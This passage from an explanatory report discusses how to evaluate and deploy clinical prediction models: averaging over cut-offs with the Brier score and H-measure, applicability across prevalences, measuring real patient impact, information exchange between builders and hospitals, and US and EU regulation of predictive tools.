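Published studies often skip this step. *Development and validation of a prediction model for in-hospital mortality*, a 2026 study of intensive care patients with cirrhosis and sepsis, reports a benefit at cut-offs from about 5% to 78%. Few treatments would be sensible at both ends of that range. *External validation and recalibration of the psychosis metabolic risk calculator (PsyMetRiC)* took its upper limit of 35% from the study that introduced the model. This makes the two tests comparable, but a Dutch clinic may need a different limit than the model's original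 users did.

The curve alone may be enough to advise users within an agreed range of cut-offs. If one model is best throughout the range, every user in it should choose that model. If treating everyone is better below some cut-off, the builder can tell users with lower cut-offs not to use the model. When the results are less clear, *A simple, step-by-step guide* recommends considering a full decision analysis, with separate figures for benefits, harms and costs.

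### Averaging over many cut-offs

When the curves of two models cross within the range, a builder who can release only one must decide how much weight to give each cut-off. One option is to use the Brier score, which weights all cut-offs between 0 and 1 equally.

Suppose users' cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a user with cut-off c loses c for a false positive and 1 − c for a false negative, compared with a perfect decision. If a healthy patient has a predicted risk of p, every user with a cut-off below p treats that patient needlessly, and the average loss across all users is p²/2. If a sick patient has a predicted risk of p, every user with a cut-off above p fails to treat, and the average loss is (1 − p)²/2. The Brier penalties for these two patients are p² and (1 − p)², so the Brier score is twice the users' average loss.

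Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers objected in 2017 that this average includes cut-offs no doctor would use. In the case of ADNEX, only 35% of the weight falls between 5% and 40%. They compared simulated tests for a disease that affects 20% of patients. Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison, which included these two tests:

| Test | AUROC | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% |
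|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Highly specific | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A user with a 5% cut-off should prefer the sensitive test, although its Brier score is nearly three times as high as the other test's. The AUROC doesn't distinguish the two tests.

Flores and colleagues accept the objection but propose averaging over a narrower range of cut-offs. For a range of 5% to 40%, the tester raises every prediction below 5% to 5% and lowers those above 40% to 40%, calculates the Brier score, and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment. A healthy patient with a predicted risk of 3% then adds nothing to the result, because no user in the range would treat. A predicted risk of 70% adds as much as one of 40%, because every user in the range would treat at either. In the simulation, averaging over cut-offs from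 5% to 20% ranked the sensitive test first.

The narrower range can change which model a builder should release. Doctors disagree about whether a patient's risk of breast cancer should be 1.66%, 2% or 3% before they offer the drug tamoxifen to prevent it. Flores and colleagues compared four models, one of which they built for a 2% cut-off. That model had a much worse Brier score than the others (0.0415 compared with 0.0263), but its average loss over cut-offs from 1.66% to 3% was 18% lower.

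Flores and colleagues argue that averaging net benefit over the range gives a result that is hard to interpret. Suppose all users consider a missed cancer equally bad, with a loss of 1, and differ only in how much they mind treatment. Treating a sick patient is then worth 0.95 to a user with a 5% cut-off and 0.60 to a user with a 40% cut-off. Net benefit counts both as one true positive, so the average combines quantities in different units. The Brier score uses the same unit for everyone, but this is an advantage only if users agree on how bad a missed case is, and some don't.

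The AUROC also averages over cut-offs. The statistician David Hand showed in 2009 that, for a calibrated model, it reflects the average loss of users whose cut-offs are distributed like the model's own predictions. If a model gives most patients a risk near 2%, users with cut-offs near 2% count most. The AUROC therefore weights the same users differently for two models with different predictions, for reasons unrelated to anyone's costs.

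Hand's alternative, the H-measure, fixes the weights in advance for all models. Hand recommended a curve that is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0 and 100%, with weight 6c(1 − c) at cut-off c. The weights therefore don't depend on the model's predictions, but the curve suits few medical decisions. Cut-offs below 10%, where most decisions about statins fall, get less than 3% of the total weight, compared with 10% in the Brier score. A tester can choose a different curve, and researchers have proposed lopsided ones that peak at a cut-off experts suggest. Flores and colleagues reply that experts can name a lowest and highest cut-off more easily than they can say how sharply the weights should fall on either side of a peak.

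Researchers often report none of these measures. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half of the papers that tested yes-or-no classifiers used accuracy, and fewer than 15% used a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

The recommendations for medicine differ mainly in how to handle uncertain cut-offs. Van Calster and colleagues, who compared 32 measures, recommend always reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks among patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of usefulness such as a decision curve. They consider the Brier score useful for comparing models on the same patients, but find no intuitive meaning in its value. Flores and colleagues recommend net benefit when the cut-off is known and an average over a limited range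 of cut-offs when it isn't. Users who know their cut-off need the decision curve's value at that point, because a model with a good average can still perform poorly there. Model designers need the average only to choose between models whose curves cross.

### When prevalence is also unknown

A decision curve from one hospital can mislead another where the disease is rarer or more common. Liu, Wei and Lehmann, in *Applicability Area*, hold the ratio of benefit to harm fixed and vary the prevalence instead. For each cut-off on the model's scale, they calculate the range of prevalences at which following the model beats both treating everyone and treating no one. With TPR for the sensitivity and FPR for the share of healthy patients flagged, and ignoring any cost of the test itself, the limits are

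lower: FPR · H / (FPR · H + TPR · B)

upper: (1 − FPR) · H / ((1 − FPR) · H + (1 − TPR) · B)

The applicability area is the width of this range added up over all cut-offs, and its largest possible value is 1.

If the benefit is 16 times the harm, ADNEX's 6% cut-off is useful at prevalences from about 2% to 66%, while its 31% cut-off is useful only from about 1% to 31%. The 31% cut-off was therefore worse than operating on everyone at the actual prevalence of 41%, but it would be better at a clinic where 20% of women had cancer. These ranges assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both may change if the second clinic's patients are also less seriously ill.

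A test on diabetes data compared 40 models, made by combining five methods with eight ratios of benefit to harm. The model with the largest area ranked only 23rd by AUROC, but this exaggerates the disagreement between the two measures because the area shrinks as the ratio grows. One logistic regression kept an AUROC of about 0.835 while its area fell from 0.252 at a ratio of 1 to zero at a ratio of 10. The measures could also disagree at the same ratio. With benefit equal to harm, XGBoost had a larger area than logistic regression (0.286) but a lower AUROC (0.795).

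The total area also counts a tiny improvement as much as a large one and includes cut-offs that nobody with the stated costs would choose. Its developers list the fixed ratio of benefit to harm and the lack of uncertainty estimates as further limitations. The range of prevalences at a hospital's own cut-off is more informative than the total, and a builder could publish it next to the decision curve.

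### Whether patients do better

Net benefit is calculated from stored records. It counts the full benefit of treatment for every sick patient whose predicted risk is above the cut-off, as if all of them were treated and none would have been treated without the model. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 363 models for cardiovascular disease, which found that the usefulness of most was unclear, partly because nobody had studied their effect on care.

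Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and treatment would lower each one's risk of dying by 20 percentage points. If all 100 receive treatment because of the model, 20 fewer die. But suppose doctors look at the recommendation for only 80 of them and decide to treat 60, and 45 receive the treatment. If none of the 45 would have had it without the model, nine fewer die. If 30 of the 100 would have had it anyway, the model leads to 15 extra treatments and prevents three deaths.

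*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* distinguishes availability, use, adherence and execution. Availability means that the hospital has installed the model, and use means that a recommendation entered a particular decision. Adherence means that the doctor's intended treatment matches the recommendation, and execution means that the patient receives that intended treatment. The paper compares care without the model with four ways of using it, in which doctors either always follow the recommendation or sometimes change it, and patients either always receive the intended treatment or sometimes don't. An ordinary decision curve describes only the case in which doctors always follow the recommendation and patients always receive the intended treatment. The paper suggests drawing a curve for each of the four cases and comparing each with usual care.

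The overall adherence rate isn't enough to predict the result. In one of the paper's examples, the model recommends treatment for two equally large groups. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 points in the first group and does nothing in the second. If doctors follow 90% of recommendations in the first group and 50% in the second, overall adherence is 70%. Reversing those percentages keeps adherence at 70% but leads to four more bad outcomes per 100 patients. Higher adherence isn't always better, because a doctor who overrides the model may have noticed something the model doesn't include.

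A randomised trial of access to a model measures only the effect of making it available. If the results are disappointing, it could be that nobody looked at the score, that doctors disagreed with it, or that the hospital had no beds, and each problem needs a different remedy. To find out why a model did or didn't help, researchers therefore also need to record what happened at each step after doctors got access. They can't simply compare patients whose doctors opened the score with patients whose doctors didn't, because doctors may open it more often for the patients who worry them.

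Trials are expensive, so researchers often rely on existing records, and what they can learn depends on what those records contain. If a hospital has never used the model, researchers can calculate what the model would have recommended but not how doctors would have responded, so they have to assume a response or use one observed at another hospital. If the hospital does use the model, researchers need a log of each use to separate decisions made with it from decisions made without it. Treatment that matches the recommendation doesn't prove that the doctor saw it, since the doctor might have chosen the same treatment anyway.

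Even a log can mislead if it records only that a score appeared on a screen. Records also rarely separate what the doctor intended from what the patient received, so when a patient refuses treatment, it can look as if the doctor rejected the recommendation.

Modelling can indicate beforehand how much these steps matter. The paper cites a study of the HEART score, which doctors use for patients with chest pain. The projected outcomes and costs depended on how often doctors followed the score and whether they used other clinical information when they did not.

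Stanford's comparison of patients on either side of its alert cut-off is an observational impact study, because it measured the alert's effect given how staff actually responded to it. But the estimate applies only to patients with scores near the cut-off of 65, so another hospital couldn't use it to predict the effect of a cut-off at 40.

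## What builders and users tell each other

Many of the failures described so far happened because one organisation lacked information that the other had. Epic had validated its Deterioration Index without allowing clinicians any time to respond, while Stanford's clinicians knew they needed at least six hours. Builders and users can remain separate and still avoid such mistakes by exchanging a fairly short list of facts. In 2025 the US government began requiring builders of some medical models to supply their part of the list, but the requirement will end on 28 December 2026.

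### What each side needs to know

| The builder tells the user | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The target outcome and the period it covers | Hospitals looking for the sickest patients use a model that predicts costs |
| The population in the training data | A model that is calibrated at one hospital overstates risk at another |
| The treatment that the prediction assumes | A doctor reads the risk under current care as the risk without a statin |
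| Observed frequencies at several levels of predicted risk | A user's cut-off falls where the model is most wrong |
| Any costs or cut-off already built in | A patient with a 40% risk gets an output of 98.5%, because the builder gave sick patients 99 times the weight |

| The user tells the builder | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The available actions and how long they take | The model gives two hours' warning of an event that takes six hours to prevent |
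| How many cases staff can handle | The builder tests a cut-off that flags 200 patients for a team that can see 20 |
| The range of false alarms they would accept per missed case | The builder tests the model at cut-offs that nobody would use |
| Later changes in practice | A new treatment changes the outcome, and the old predictions become wrong |

The user needs to give the builder only a range of acceptable cut-offs, not a complete utility function. Of the things the builder needs to tell the user, the easiest to overlook is that the model was built to treat some errors as worse than others, because an output between 0 and 100% looks like a probability even when it isn't one.

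### The duties of each role

Scantamburlo and colleagues divide responsibility for fairness between the builder and the decision-maker. The builder must deliver a meaningful and robust prediction and all the information the decision-maker needs to deal with fairness and other ethical requirements. The decision-maker chooses which groups to compare, how to measure unfairness, and how much utility to give up to reduce it.

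Their example of a bank shows why a builder can't guarantee fair decisions alone. Let α be the bank's profit if a customer repays, β its loss if the customer defaults, and γ what it would earn by investing the money elsewhere. If p is the probability of repayment, the bank makes more by lending when

p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

Suppose that, for each loan of 100, the bank would lose 90 on a default and could earn 2 elsewhere. If a repaid loan earns 6, the cut-off is 92/96, or about 96%. If the bank raises its interest rate and earns 10, the cut-off falls to 92%. Here are two invented groups of 100 applicants, assuming that the higher rate doesn't make anyone more likely to default:

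| Probability of repaying | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 50 | 50 |
| 94% | 40 | 10 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 |

With the 96% cut-off, the bank lends to 50 people in each group. With the 92% cut-off, it lends to 90 in the first group and 60 in the second. Changing the cut-off turns equal acceptance rates into widely different ones, although the model and the applicants stay the same.

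The bank can foresee this only if the builder supplies the whole table. A service that returns one probability per applicant doesn't show how the predictions are distributed in each group. The bank must also decide what it means by fairness. At the 96% cut-off, both groups have the same acceptance rate, but about 52% of those who would repay in the first group get a loan, compared with 54% in the second.

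Builders sometimes try to make decisions fair before the model is finished, by adjusting the training data or adding a fairness condition during training. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that this works only if the user applies a decision rule fixed in advance. They consider that unrealistic in many cases because users are usually free to weigh other factors, so they focus on adjusting the decision rule after the model is finished.

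### Finding out what patients want

The bank decides about other people, but patients often use a prediction to decide about themselves. Scantamburlo and colleagues note that their findings don't apply directly to decisions of this second kind. In those cases, someone has to help the patient work out how good or bad each outcome would be.

Bundorf and Polyakova consider two ways a builder might do this with data, and find problems with both. One is the "consumers-like-you" method, which links millions of people's past choices to how satisfied they were, and recommends what satisfied similar people. It assumes those people chose well, but they cite plenty of evidence that people often don't. They add that if people like you made great decisions, you wouldn't need advice. In intensive care, the method has a further problem, because only survivors can report whether they were satisfied.

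The other way is to have a machine give patients an expert's recommendation. This builds the expert's preferences into the advice and ignores the differences between patients that made the question hard. Bundorf and Polyakova suggest that patients may prefer imperfect advice tailored to them over a recommendation that is right only for the average patient. They conclude that better predictions should lead doctors to spend more of their time helping patients form preferences.

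They wrote in December 2022 about systems that predict preferences from data. A chatbot can now ask a patient about the outcomes and explain the trade-offs, which is closer to what a doctor does. That removes part of their objection, but a patient with no settled view may be easily influenced by how the chatbot asks.

A hospital must decide who will ask patients about their preferences, at which appointment, and where to record the answers so that the next doctor finds them. There is usually time to ask before planned surgery. Before anyone calculates the risk for a woman with an ovarian tumour, a nurse could ask her how many needless operations she would accept to find one cancer. The surgeon could then compare her answer with the prediction. The date of the answer should be recorded too, because people may change their minds as an illness progresses.

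The builder's smaller role is to make a separate prediction for each outcome that patients care about. If hospitals share the range of answers, without names, the builder also learns which cut-offs to test.

### The American label for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the standards for certifying electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In December 2023, ONC completed a rule called HTI-1 that added requirements for predictive tools. HHS (2023) said the rule would give clinical users a consistent set of information for assessing an algorithm's fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety. It also said certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

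From January 2025, a company that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main ones, including who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) adds the target patients, the intended users, the known risks and the process for external validation. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers also had to describe uses for which the tool was not suitable. The information had to be in plain language and accessible from the software, even if only through a link.

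These attributes covered much but not all of what a user needs from a builder. A developer could describe the training data fully without explaining that many of the patients had started treatment during follow-up. It could also report performance without saying how many false alarms per missed case a suggested cut-off implies. The rule also did not require hospitals to tell developers about their staffing, treatments or costs.

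### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

ONC's proposed HTI-5 rule, published in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025, would remove the source attributes, partly for political reasons. HTI-1 had cited two orders by President Biden, on racial equity and AI safety, that President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order required agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI.

ONC also argued that the requirement didn't work. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no evidence that the rule had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data. In 2023, ONC had estimated that transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, by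 leading hospitals to choose more sensitive models. It now said it had found nothing to support such benefits.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The requirement had been in force for less than a year, which is little time for a hospital to replace a sepsis model and for anyone to study the effect. HTI-1 didn't require anyone to publish how often users opened the information, so public evidence was likely to be lacking even if some hospitals used it. The reports about clinicians came from a letter the developers' trade association sent in April 2025, about three months after the requirement began. The association's members may well be right about how clinicians behave, but they also bear the cost of compliance.

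The developers' complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The rule covered tools supplied with certified records, while other technology companies could sell similar tools without meeting it. Many hospitals use models from both kinds of company, so a hospital could have full information about one model and none about a competing one. ONC replied that it lacked the legal power to impose a single policy on everyone. The rule can still help hospitals that buy the tools it covers.

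ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes all the source attribute requirements for predictive tools, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks. The estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, which also drops 14 certification criteria and revises seven, so it doesn't measure what the source attribute requirements cost.

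Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the label. Some objected that ONC had looked for the wrong readers. A clinician on shift rarely has time to study a model's training data, but the teams that buy software and oversee its safety do. They could use the label to decide whether to switch a tool on, and later to check whether it performs as the developer promised. Before the final rule, The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) had similarly argued that regulators were wrong to treat transparency as a paperwork burden.

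ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but kept to its plan. According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency repeated that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But that rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use inputs such as race, and they will now have to do so without a guaranteed description of those inputs.

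In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also expects cheaper certification to bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. More choice helps a hospital only if it can tell which product is better, and a standard list of facts about each model made that comparison easier. The EHR Association (2026), the trade association that had written the letter, was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

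### The FDA's new guidance

The FDA had relaxed its own policy in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a medical device if it gave a risk score for a specific disease, or a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The new guidance allows some software of both kinds to avoid device regulation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if it meets the other conditions. Software for emergencies is still more likely to need review, because doctors have little time to check its reasoning.

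Making risk scores easier to offer helps users decide for themselves how much each kind of error matters. A single recommendation makes this harder, because it combines the risk with a cut-off and the doctor sees neither. Values can also affect whether only one option is appropriate, as they did for the two hospitals with different cut-offs for ovarian surgery.

The exemption still gives vendors a reason to describe their models, because professionals must be able to review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. ONC leaves the safety of algorithms partly to the FDA, which leaves some of them unreviewed on the condition that clinicians can check them. But if clinicians have neither the time nor the training to do so, as ONC argues in support of HTI-5, that condition offers patients little protection.

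### Duties on both sides in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on both builders and users of "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as SCHUFA's, and systems that triage emergency patients. The Act calls the builder a provider and the user a deployer.

A provider must supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups and information about the training data. They must help deployers interpret the output, and describe any changes the provider has planned and how people should oversee the system.

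Deployers must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and, where relevant, report what they find to the provider. If they have reason to think the system poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

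The duty to report back is the main difference from HTI-1. A hospital in Boston could find that a model overstated risk and never tell the vendor, whereas a European provider must have a system for collecting such information. But the Act doesn't require deployers to say how much each kind of error matters to them, so a provider could comply and still recommend a cut-off that suits few of its customers.

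Under the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A change that the provider planned and assessed in advance doesn't count as substantial. Providers who want hospitals to choose their own cut-offs or recalibrate the model therefore have good reason to list these changes and their permitted range in the instructions.

These duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

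### Whether anyone reads the documents

There is little direct evidence about who reads such documents or what they do afterwards. ONC's lack of evidence concerns one label in its first year. Its critics plausibly claim that purchasing and safety teams were the real readers, but they give no figures either. Most US hospitals that adopt predictive models evaluate their accuracy, so someone there has a use for the information, but they may not rely on a vendor's account of it.

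Details of a validation can change a decision, as they did when Stanford retested Epic's score with a time lag. But Stanford had the staff and data to run that test, and a small hospital that noticed the same gap in the validation might not.

Disclosure also doesn't help if the reader misses its significance. The vendor of the American model that predicted costs could have stated the target outcome in one line, but a buyer might still have assumed, as many people would, that expensive patients are the sickest. It would have been more useful to add a warning that patients with equal costs can differ in health, along with figures for the main groups.

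A trial could test whether the documents help hospital committees avoid faulty models. Researchers could ask committees to choose between several models, some with a serious fault such as an unsuitable target outcome. They would randomly give half the committees the full documents and the other half a sales brochure. If both groups chose the faulty models equally often, ONC would have a much better argument than a lack of public evidence. Counting how often people open a document is cheaper but can understate its influence, because one reading by a purchasing committee can affect every patient in a hospital.

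### Who does the work inside each organisation

Hospitals can put some of the lost requirements into their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to demand the information in the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every update. Large hospital systems can probably insist on this, but small hospitals have less bargaining power and could do better with a contract that many hospitals have agreed on. Hospitals could also use their contracts to ask for what HTI-1 left out, especially the treatment a prediction assumes and the false alarms a default cut-off would produce.

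Joint design teams are most useful before training, when the target outcome is still easy to change. A nurse can explain how long a response takes, and a manager can say how many alerts the staff can answer. A vendor with hundreds of customers can't form a team with each, so it would have to choose a few. If it chooses only large teaching hospitals, the model may suit hospitals with a specialist team always on call. Including some patients and a hospital with few staff would make such assumptions easier to notice.

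Every cut-off should also have a named owner, a person or committee in the user's organisation with the authority to change it. Otherwise a vendor's default can stay in place for years because nobody remembers choosing it. The owner should record the reason for the cut-off, the expected numbers of false alarms and missed cases, and what would trigger a review. At Stanford, for example, the trigger might be the hospital gaining or losing a rapid response team. The owner must be able to speak for the people affected by false alarms and missed cases, so a committee that sets an alarm's cut-off should include someone from the ward and someone who represents patients.

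A small hospital can often recalibrate a model on its own data. Suppose it admits 2,000 patients a year, and a model's predictions imply 120 cases of sepsis, but only 60 occur. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 15, so the model clearly overstates risk there. The hospital can correct this simply by roughly halving every patient's odds. A predicted risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, which become 1 to 8, or about 11%. This needs far less data than training a new model, but it can't fix a model that ranks patients badly.

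Ideally, the hospital should make this correction with data from a trial period in which the model runs but staff don't see its scores, because staff who respond to alarms may prevent some of the events the model predicts.

Builders must warn users before they update a model, because even an improvement can change what a cut-off means. Suppose a hospital's alarm goes off at a predicted risk of 10%, but the model doubles the true risk, so staff have been responding to patients with a true risk of 5% or more. After an update corrects the error, the alarm goes off only at a true risk of 10% or more, and the number of false alarms the hospital implicitly accepts to avoid one missed case falls from 19 to nine. The ward may welcome fewer alarms, but patients with a true risk between 5% and 10% no longer get a visit. If the hospital was content with the old policy, it should lower the cut-off to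 5%, as the 2026 guideline lowered the cut-offs for statins when the calculator changed.

Before updating a model, the builder should run the old and new versions on the same patients and report how many each would flag at the current cut-off, and who they are. The hospital can then choose a new cut-off before the update takes effect. It would not know to do this from a notice that only announces "improved accuracy".

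Users also need to keep records of what they do with the output. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a pilot in six states. In it, Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Figures that became public through a lawsuit show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the total rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The AI may simply have referred the cases it couldn't settle to reviewers, so the figures don't prove that it was wrong about those 22. But the vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied requests, which gives them a financial reason to approve too few. Medicare can check whether this is happening only if it has a record of both the AI's decisions and the reviewers'.
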